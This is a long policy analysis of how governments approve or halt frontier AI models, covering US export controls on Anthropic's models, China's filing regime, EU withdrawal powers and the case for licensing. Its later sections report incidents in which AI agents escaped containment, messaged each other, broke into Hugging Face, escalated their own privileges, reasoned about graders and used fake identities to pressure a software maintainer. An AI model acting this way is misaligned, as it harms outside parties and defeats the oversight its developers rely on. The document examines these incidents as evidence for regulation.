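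Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, defended the decision. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, had linked the letter to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. S&P Global reported Kessler's reply that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards may still have a flaw, but it is unclear from them what the evaluation had found by 12 June.

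Anthropic could not lawfully refuse this time, but it could apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. It had less protection than an ordinary exporter, because the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications but, according to Kessler, do not have to sign off on an "is informed" letter. Anthropic negotiated. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking it to vacate the order. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, an account by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on whether the directive was legal.

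### How the models came back

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it sent Anthropic a letter allowing it to restore Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) noted that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it no longer needed a licence for either model, and Fable was available again on 1 July.

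In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refuses more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will report significant jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government tests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the controls ended after Anthropic made these commitments. Anthropic describes them as partly a continuation of work it was already doing, so it is hard to know how much the government extracted.

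A licensing regulator also attaches conditions to its approvals, and Lutnick used a regulator's language when he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quoted the remark. Ten days before the directive, the president had signed an order disclaiming any preclearance of models.

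OpenAI's experience is better evidence of a de facto licence, because the company received no such letter. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a few partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch and said it had changed course at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with officials to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

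OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it waited 12 days. Two weeks earlier, it had seen what happened to a competitor that turned down a similar request. Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI would have agreed anyway, to keep good relations or because it had its own concerns about the model, but Altman clearly did not want the delay.

### Whether export law covers a hosted model

The legal question is whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to a model on an American server and reads the reply. US export rules cover "technology" as well as goods, and they treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The government's theory seems to depend on counting remote use of a model as such a release.

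Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable is probably not an export. A user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release, because it reveals nothing, and the agency has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

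The government would most likely reply that distillation can give away much of what the weights would, and Anthropic has itself often warned that foreign laboratories distil its models. The essay argues that if the chance of laborious reverse engineering does not turn object code into a controlled release, the chance of distillation should not turn a hosted model into one.

Rozenshtein, who has since joined Anthropic, was more open to the government's position in June. He thought some answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build tools for a cyberattack. On that theory, the government would still have to explain why it cut off every answer, including homework help, and its case would depend on showing that Anthropic's filters did not work. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the broader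 argument for the directive. It argues that export controls have long applied to intangible technology, that a frontier model has obvious military as well as civilian uses, and that a cautious official would stop the transfer first and settle the technical argument later.

The provisions that Commerce cited make its case look weaker. One covers military-intelligence uses by users from listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied to all foreign nationals, so a Canadian accountant lost access too. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits better, but it does not settle whether access is an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and Rozenshtein infers that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Legion's lawyers might therefore have had a good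 case on the text, but they would have faced judges who tend to defer to agencies. Cremean (2026), a law review article published before the directive, argued that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions.

Even if the government won on all of this, export law would give it no direct power over domestic release. Selling access to a US citizen in Ohio is not an export under any of these theories. Americans lost Fable because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials knew this and wanted the model gone for everyone. If so, the method may not work twice, because a developer that verified its customers' citizenship could obey the same letter and keep serving Americans. It would still lose its foreign sales and its foreign researchers' help, which might be enough to make it give in.

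### The August framework, the accord and the December deadlines

The voluntary framework that Trump ordered in June was due by 1 August. The administration reportedly finished it early that month and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The framework is meant for developers of highly capable general-purpose models but reportedly leaves out open-weight models, so in practice it concerns developers that host their own models.

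A hosted-model developer can refuse to take part, at least formally, but a company outside the discussions cannot read the criteria. Because the benchmark is classified, the company can find out whether its model is covered only by asking. If officials delay a release under the framework, the company has no published rule to cite and no obvious person to appeal to. Several senators wrote to the administration to ask for details.

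The next step was public and much gentler. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed an accord on frontier safety. Lau and colleagues recorded that it committed each company to internal controls, outside auditors, a dedicated oversight team and an independent committee to review the findings. Trump called it "morally binding" (Webindia123, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

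On the same day, Trump signed a separate order making "super intelligence" the government's preferred name for AI, hence the name of the Super Intelligence Force he announced soon afterwards. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026).

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the Force and the six companies agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee.

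These pledges remain voluntary. The companies and the Force set no date for finishing the audits, so an auditor hired on December 31, 2026 could spend all of 2027 on the work. Companies can also stay out, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign in September. Neither the accord nor the new deadlines require an official's consent for any release, so this part of the year's activity was not licensing, judged by what happens to a developer that refuses. It has less legal force than California's disclosure law, which carries fines.

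### Licensing in all but name

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank in Washington, makes the fullest case that the United States now has a licensing system. It concedes that no single step created one, but argues that over several steps officials decided what standard a model had to meet, who could have it early and when the public could have it, which is most of what a licensing agency does. Transformer had reached the same conclusion within days of the June letter. It called the result the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary, imposed after release and lacked agreed thresholds for danger.

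The Center is a persistent critic of Trump, so politics may explain some of its criticism. But the free-market R Street Institute also called the June directive the preclearance regime that the executive order had disclaimed, and the libertarian Cato Institute objected to the lack of a reasoned and transparent process. These organisations agree on what happened in June, although they disagree about whether AI needs more regulation.

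Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains how pressure on developers to take part can build without further orders. Because the government helps choose the trusted partners, a developer that takes part can win favour and early customers, while one that stays out has to guess at a classified threshold. Reddy also considers that a laboratory might decline to take part, betting that officials will not escalate, and that the framework would then become irrelevant. He thinks this unlikely after Anthropic's experience.

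The administration describes the same events differently. The order's text rules out a licence. At the September signing, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On this view, OpenAI agreed to a request, as companies often do when national security is at stake, and the directive to Anthropic responded to one dangerous fault and ended when the company fixed it. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

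That account fits the accord but not June and early July. During those weeks one developer refused a request and lost its product, and another accepted a delay it did not want until officials cleared the launch, which amounted to a de facto licence. It is harder to tell whether that licence outlasted the summer, because the critics' main evidence comes from the 26 days between the letter to Anthropic and the clearance of GPT-5.6. Commerce still has the same export powers, and every developer knows it. If a company declines the August framework and launches a covered model anyway, and officials take no action against it, that will show the framework is voluntary.

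### Speed and discretion

Commerce could issue the directive without a hearing, a published finding or agreement from other departments, and the models were offline the same evening. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks believed, a process that took weeks might have been useless.

But Congress could allow the same speed without the secrecy, as the FRONTIER bill would through its emergency orders. The June controls lasted 18 days, so one provisional order under the bill would have covered them. Requiring a written finding first might have delayed the letter by a few hours, but it would have given Anthropic something specific to answer or fix.

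The lack of a standard did more damage than the haste. If Anthropic's tests are right, the government restricted one company's models for something that several others could also do, without explaining why it treated them differently. The Pentagon was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, so many people suspected a grudge. The Center for American Progress allows that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects that outsiders couldn't tell whether it was legitimate. Its example is a president who, before an election, secretly names the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, a trusted partner.

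The episode is weak evidence for either side of the licensing debate, though both have used it. Opponents can point to an arbitrary decision, but Anthropic had no standard, deadline or route to court, all of which a licensing law would normally provide. Supporters can point to a dispute that ended in under three weeks with better safeguards, but that took a cabinet secretary's personal attention to one company's models, which a licensing office with a queue of applications could not offer.

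A strong licence such as the one in the MONITOR Act might not have kept Fable off the market. In the weeks before launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, apparently without finding the technique that alarmed officials a few days after it. A regulator with the same evidence might well have approved the release on 9 June, and by 12 June would have needed the power to halt it.

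## Approval and registration rules in China, the European Union and India

Since 2023, China has required AI companies to get official acceptance before they open a chatbot to the public. The European Union gained the power to take a model off its market in August 2026. India asked companies to get prior permission in March 2024 and dropped the idea two weeks later. Nobody designed these rules as a licence for frontier models, but they have already run into practical problems that the American bills leave unresolved.

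### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the government if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice this covers all public-facing AI services, including foreign ones. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the main filing, according to a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that runs the system (*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026).

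Formally, Article 17 requires only registration, under a procedure borrowed from a 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms that gave companies ten working days after launch to file their details. Regulators then added a second, much stricter filing for generative AI. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise pieced together how this second filing works from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024, and warned that the procedure was poorly formalised and kept changing.

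A company usually starts with the older algorithm filing. It submits its business licence, the identity of the employee responsible for the algorithm, a technical description and a security self-assessment on an official template. This step is largely a formality. It can still take up to 40 working days, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*

If the product is open to the public, the company then files the model itself. It submits its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. It also creates test accounts for the provincial office of the CAC, so that officials, or agencies working for them, can question the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. This second filing seems to take three to six months. A company that passes receives a filing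 number, which it must display in the product along with the model's name.

### What Chinese regulators test

The company does the first round of testing itself. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks to look for. The first eight come under "socialist core values" and include pornography and incitement to subvert state power. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest concern commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

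The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and must try at least 1,000 of them on the model. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. It must also try at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second group includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss China.

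The standard is formally a recommendation. Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that provincial offices often expect more, and that the technology company NetEase advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%.

A frontier regulator would learn very little from these tests. A model can give 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 and still meet the 90% pass rate. That may be tolerable for biased remarks, but a single usable answer about making a pathogen could be unacceptable. Bit Wise also noted that the draft standard did not require red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into misbehaving. The jailbreak that led to Fable's withdrawal in June was such a trick, and a list of plain questions would probably have missed it.

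Chinese officials know about the larger dangers. Under an earlier technical document, developers were to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help to make weapons, but the drafters of the national standard dropped the passage and did not restore it in the final list of risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a separate Chinese framework that covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. A company can apparently complete the filing without any test for either risk.

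### A register that works as a licence

Scholars have disagreed about whether this system is registration or licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who thought regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Sheehan's reading now looks more accurate. Pi and colleagues, writing two years after Bit Wise's interviews, also describe the system as pre-market approval. A company that launches without filing risks a forced takedown, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal charges against the people responsible. Some app stores refuse to list an AI app that has no filing number. Because a developer cannot launch while the regulator stays silent, the model filing is a strong licence for public services, even if the text of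 Article 17 suggests otherwise.

The informality disadvantages companies. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the face-to-face consultations and testing. One of the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed said it isn't really possible to fail, because a company that does not pass just changes its model and tries again. Some companies may repeat this for a long time, and a company that is never refused has no decision to appeal. The CAC publishes only the successes, so outsiders can't tell how many companies gave up.

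The system has nevertheless grown quickly. Cui (2025) reports 64 filed services in December 2023 and 302 a year later. Another 446 in 2025 brought the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Based on the CAC's latest count, officials have accepted about 50 a month in 2026, up from about 37 a month in 2025.

In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings. The agency has kept filings moving partly by sending apps that only call an already filed model through a lighter registration with a local office. By the end of October, 955 had registered this way. Officials also have reasons to want filings to succeed. Shenzhen, for example, has offered subsidies of up to 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000) for each registered algorithm.

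So prior approval does not have to halt an industry, contrary to the most sweeping objection to licensing. But the Chinese figures are a poor guide to how long a frontier licence would take. Provincial officials can put the same questions to hundreds of chatbots, whereas testing whether one new model could break into a power grid takes scarce experts and may need new tests each time. An American regulator would have far fewer applications than the CAC, but each would be much harder to judge.

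### Why open weights flourished alongside the filing

Chinese companies publish many of the world's most popular open-weight models, even though their government has one of the strictest approval systems for AI. 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), an industry bulletin from a Chinese research centre, reported in July that these models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide.

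China's Interim Measures apply to services. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes them as covering generative AI offered to the public in mainland China, but not internal research and use. Publishing model weights online is a different act from running a chatbot for people in Shanghai. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that the measures apply to open and closed models alike, which is true once somebody offers either kind to the Chinese public. The duty then falls on whoever runs the service.

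If a Chinese company had built Heron, its engineers could have used it from the first day. The company could probably also have published the weights while the CAC was still testing the model. Only the Chinese chatbot would have had to wait. DeepSeek, whose open-weight model caused a sensation in January 2025, shows that a company can both release weights and register. It was in the register by June 2024 and also helped draft the national standard.

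China's approval rule coexists with open weights because it does not cover the publication of weights, so it offers no evidence that a licence for frontier models could do the same. Officials may still influence what is published, since a Chinese company would be unlikely to release weights that its government had privately asked it to withhold. Such influence is hard to see from outside, and an American regulator bound by published rules and courts could not rely on it.

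### The European Union's duties on developers

No company needs permission to release a general-purpose model in the EU. The AI Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses such a risk, and the European Commission can designate smaller ones. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, but does not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model.

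The Act describes the duties in broad terms and leaves the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show some other way that it complies with the Act. A signatory with a systemic-risk model must decide in advance how much risk it will accept and test the model against that standard. Around the time of release, it must send a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must also bring in outside evaluators, although CSIS notes that a company is excused if its model is similar to another that already counts as safe or if it cannot find qualified experts. The second exception could excuse many companies while such experts are scarce.

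The Code covers more kinds of harm than the American state laws do, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. It gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

### The power to withdraw a model

These duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, lists the powers that started that day. The Office can demand documents, get access to a model in order to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

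The strongest of these powers is in Article 93 of the Act. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. This is a halt power, since the developer doesn't need permission to release the model. It goes further than the FRONTIER bill's emergency orders in one respect, because the Commission need not find that a catastrophe is imminent. The Commission can also evaluate a model before release, according to Stan, but the developer need not delay the launch until the evaluation is finished.

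A developer can refuse such a request, though, and the main penalty under the Act is a fine. The company behind Heron takes in about $2.7 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be about $80 million, or roughly half a percent of what it spent on AI development over three years. A company might accept such a fine to keep an important model on sale, although it would also risk further fines and damage to its relations with every government in Europe. At FRONTIER's top daily penalty, a single violation could cost the company more than the European maximum after nine days.

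### Enforcement by late 2026

The AI Office has started slowly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their safety duties. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers and covered copyright as well as safety.

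The Commission's language has been tougher than its actions. When a journalist asked on 11 September about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, thought it was new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall over particular incidents.

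By late November, the Commission was still gathering information. It had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It had also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter, which the advocacy group Future of Life Institute publishes, also describes an open letter urging European leaders to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The Commission had apparently not yet fined any developer under these powers or had any model withdrawn.

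This caution may be sensible after only four months, but the Office also has trouble finding things out. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. The signatories of the open letter also say that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The Office has since opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints. But checking what developers say will take staff, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the Office's evaluation unit at 36 people, about one for each company that received a request.

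The lesson for American legislators is that a power to stop a model is of little use unless someone can quickly and independently find out what the model does. A strong licence would help, because a developer that wants approval has a reason to hand over the evidence. The regulator would still need staff, and one with 36 evaluators could delay releases that a better-funded regulator would approve.

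The EU is a poor comparison for an American regulator because most of the leading developers are American. The EU can keep a model from European customers but can't easily stop a company from training it, using it internally or selling it elsewhere. An American regulator would have the companies' offices and many of their data centres within its jurisdiction, so it could do much more with the same legal power, and its mistakes would harm the companies more.

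### India's two-week permission rule

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory to online platforms. Under the advisory, anyone making an "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI model available to Indian users first needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India". Platforms also had to label such models as fallible and report on their compliance within 15 days.

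The advisory came weeks before a general election, after Google's Gemini angered ministers with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. It therefore dealt with unlawful content, bias and threats to the electoral process, and did not cover the catastrophic risks that the American bills address.

Entrepreneurs and investors objected at once. The advisory did not define "unreliable", a word that fits every language model to some degree. It provided no application form, no deadline for an answer and no standard for giving permission. Its legal basis was doubtful, because the ministry relied on a law about online intermediaries that contains no procedure for licensing AI models. On 4 March the junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, wrote on social media that only large platforms needed permission and start-ups did not, although the advisory made no such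 distinction.

The ministry replaced it on 15 March. It dropped the permission requirement and the compliance report, and now asked only that platforms label under-tested or unreliable models and warn users about them. The government did not revive the permission requirement in its main policy document since then, the AI governance guidelines of November 2025, which relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures.

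India's rule is poor evidence about how licensing works, though opponents of licensing often use it as an easy example. It lasted two weeks, and there is no sign that the ministry ever ruled on an application. It does show what happens when officials require permission before they have built a way to grant it. The US Commerce Department did something similar to Anthropic in June 2026 and got its way, because it could rely on export law and had only one company to deal with. India's ministry had addressed a whole industry with little more than an advisory.

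## The argument for requiring approval, premise by premise

China has shown that a government can require approval without stopping its AI industry, but not that a frontier licence would make anyone safer. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known early argument that it would. It described three problems with the most capable models: a model may have dangerous abilities that nobody expected, its safeguards may fail once people are using it, and others may soon copy, steal or reproduce it. Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023, and that it would be warranted only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate.

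Their case therefore depends on facts that can change. It comes down to five premises:

1. Some frontier models can cause severe harm.
2. Liability and recall come too late to prevent it.
3. Tests before the decision can reveal the danger.
4. A government agency can judge those tests well and fairly.
5. The harm avoided outweighs the cost of delay and of concentrating the industry in fewer companies.

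The argument for a strong licence needs all five premises. Someone who accepts only the first three might still want mandatory tests with published results, but would not trust officials with the approval decision.

### The Zero Energy result

The best recent evidence for the first premise comes from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with proper security controls and no deliberate weak spot. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 at a median cost of about $168, and that its fastest run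 took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

Several conditions helped the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. No security team was watching the network, so the test could not show whether real defenders would have caught the intruder. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold, although they had no login details. But the models had no internet access, and the institute thinks they can probably do more than the test required.

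A second evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, had less dramatic results. It includes attempts to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

The public gets these models with their safeguards on. OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. This estimate is rough, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It also doesn't apply to someone who steals the weights and removes the safeguards.

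Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that Iran apparently came very close to disrupting water supplies in parts of the United States with a cyberattack that had nothing to do with AI. A licence can prevent only the harm that a model adds, and some attackers are already dangerous without AI. Anderljung and colleagues accept this, and would call an ability dangerous only if access to it significantly increased the risk.

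Still, it would be a much bigger problem if anyone with a few hundred dollars could do what now takes a state's hackers. Nobody has shown that a model can do this against an alert defender, but it is far more plausible than it was in April. The best result then was Mythos Preview's, on a small, weakly defended network where the testers had planted a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Martin's old agency responded to the December result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. The first premise has good support for cyberattacks, at least where safeguards fail, but Zero Energy provides no evidence about biological weapons or other dangers.

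### Harm that comes before release

Lawsuits compensate people after a disaster, though the prospect of paying may make a company more careful beforehand. Lawsuits work badly for the largest harms. The company behind Heron took in $8 billion over three years and could not pay for $100 billion of damage. Because it would pay only a fraction of that amount, it has too little reason to prevent the damage. The victims would also have to prove that Heron, rather than some other tool, made the attack possible.

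Recall works better, at least for a hosted model. In June, Anthropic took Fable offline the evening the government's letter arrived. For published weights, recall hardly works. Even with a hosted model, officials can act only after somebody notices the harm, which can take a while.

The clearest example is OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026, which the company describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May and June it was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Agents, meaning copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own, were supposed to work in isolation, but they found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July and resumed its tests. By 8 July, agents stuck on a very difficult hacking test had got around the controls again, and they soon began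 looking for the answers on outside services.

Over the next few days, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company linked it to Hugging Face the next day. One of its teams had seen some of the odd behaviour in late May, but the managers who handled the July problem had not grasped its significance. The agents had also got into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test in which another internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access.

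A licence required at release would not have covered any of this, because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. A licence for internal deployment might not have covered it either, because the break-in happened during a test of dangerous abilities, and a regulator would want to see such a test before approving a model. Preventing the break-in would have required someone to check OpenAI's containment before the testing began.

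Anderljung and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They argued that a licence for release might not be enough, since a company may use a model internally, or have it stolen, before releasing it. They suggested that a separate licence for development could require a risk assessment before each large training run and protection against theft.

Martin draws a different lesson from that summer's three testing incidents, one of which occurred at the AI Security Institute. He sees them largely as failures of procedure, because nobody was fully monitoring the agents in real time. If he is right, the obvious remedy is to require companies to isolate and monitor such tests, and to have inspectors enforce the rule. No official would need to approve a model. Prior approval would help only if a single failure could be so harmful that inspectors should not wait for one before acting.

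### What tests can reveal

Tests can find a danger before a model is released. The AI Security Institute examined a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, and OpenAI says it then released the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber work. A regulator with the same test results would have had good grounds to require those safeguards.

Showing that a model is safe is much harder. Anderljung and colleagues note that nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything it might do, and that users later extend its abilities with better prompts, new tools and further training. A model's failure at a task is also weak evidence that it can't do the task. The institute acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different instructions.

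This favours a halt power, which requires officials to show that a model is dangerous, over a strong licence, which requires the developer to show that it is safe. Supporters of licensing can reply that no regulator demands certainty. A developer could qualify by testing thoroughly, fixing what it finds and showing that its safeguards hold up against skilled attackers. But that is a weaker standard than the one Hassett described in the spring, when he spoke of releasing models after somebody had proved them safe.

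Rare behaviour is a particular problem. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in July in which the institute gave agents access to the open internet and some of them acted against real people and organisations. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm.

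Such actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, a tester would need about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, and a tester who stopped after five would miss it about two times in three. The real odds would differ from model to model, since Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. The runs were also not independent, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

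A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. If it can tell the two apart, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour later. The findings from the summer are mixed. OpenAI's agents read the published paper and code behind their hacking test and reasoned at length about how the grader would score them, but reached the wrong conclusion. Many already had the answer that OpenAI's grader required, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they expected a stricter check. The AI Security Institute could not be certain when its agents took their actions to be real and when they took them to be part of a fictional exercise. Neither case shows a model hiding an ability in order to pass a safety review. But a model would have to reason about its examiners to do that, and some models now reason about them without prompting.

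Measurement is also falling behind models' abilities. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time it was used. Once a model passes the hardest available test every time, the result no longer shows how much further its abilities go.

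### An agency with $10 million

In the United States, the testing would probably fall at least partly to CAISI, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The company behind Heron spends 500 times CAISI's budget on AI development.

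Twelve runs of Zero Energy would cost only about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, but few people can design such a network, keep the agents contained and judge what the results mean. CAISI has lost staff and struggled to keep a director. One lasted only days in April, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next resigned in July after three months, leaving the head of CAISI's parent institute in charge.

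The proposed workload is far beyond an office of this size. Under the SAFE AI Act, the office could police the pace of each company's development, and government evaluators would test every covered model. The MONITOR Act would use private auditors, but government staff would still have to understand the auditors' reports and decide. Congress could provide the money. In June, a House committee advanced Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even with new funding, building a staff of experienced evaluators would take time, so a law that required approval from its first day would probably create a queue.

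Another worry is whether CAISI would be fair. In August, members of Congress began to ask why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could help, because the president's attention might bring the centre more money, but critics fear that officials could soften its findings to please the industry.

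Opponents of licensing have a more serious fear, that a president could have officials leave a company's application unanswered because it had criticised him, or press it for chatbots that gave friendlier answers about his record. The company might lose billions while it waited for a court to rule, so it would usually give in, and the public might never hear about it. The June directive against Anthropic makes this fear hard to dismiss.

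The usual reply is correct that a good licensing law would have given Anthropic the standard, deadline and appeal it lacked in June. But an appeal is worth much less if the only people who can run the tests answer to the politicians whose decision is under appeal. Congress would need to make the testing body independent before giving anyone the power to refuse approval.

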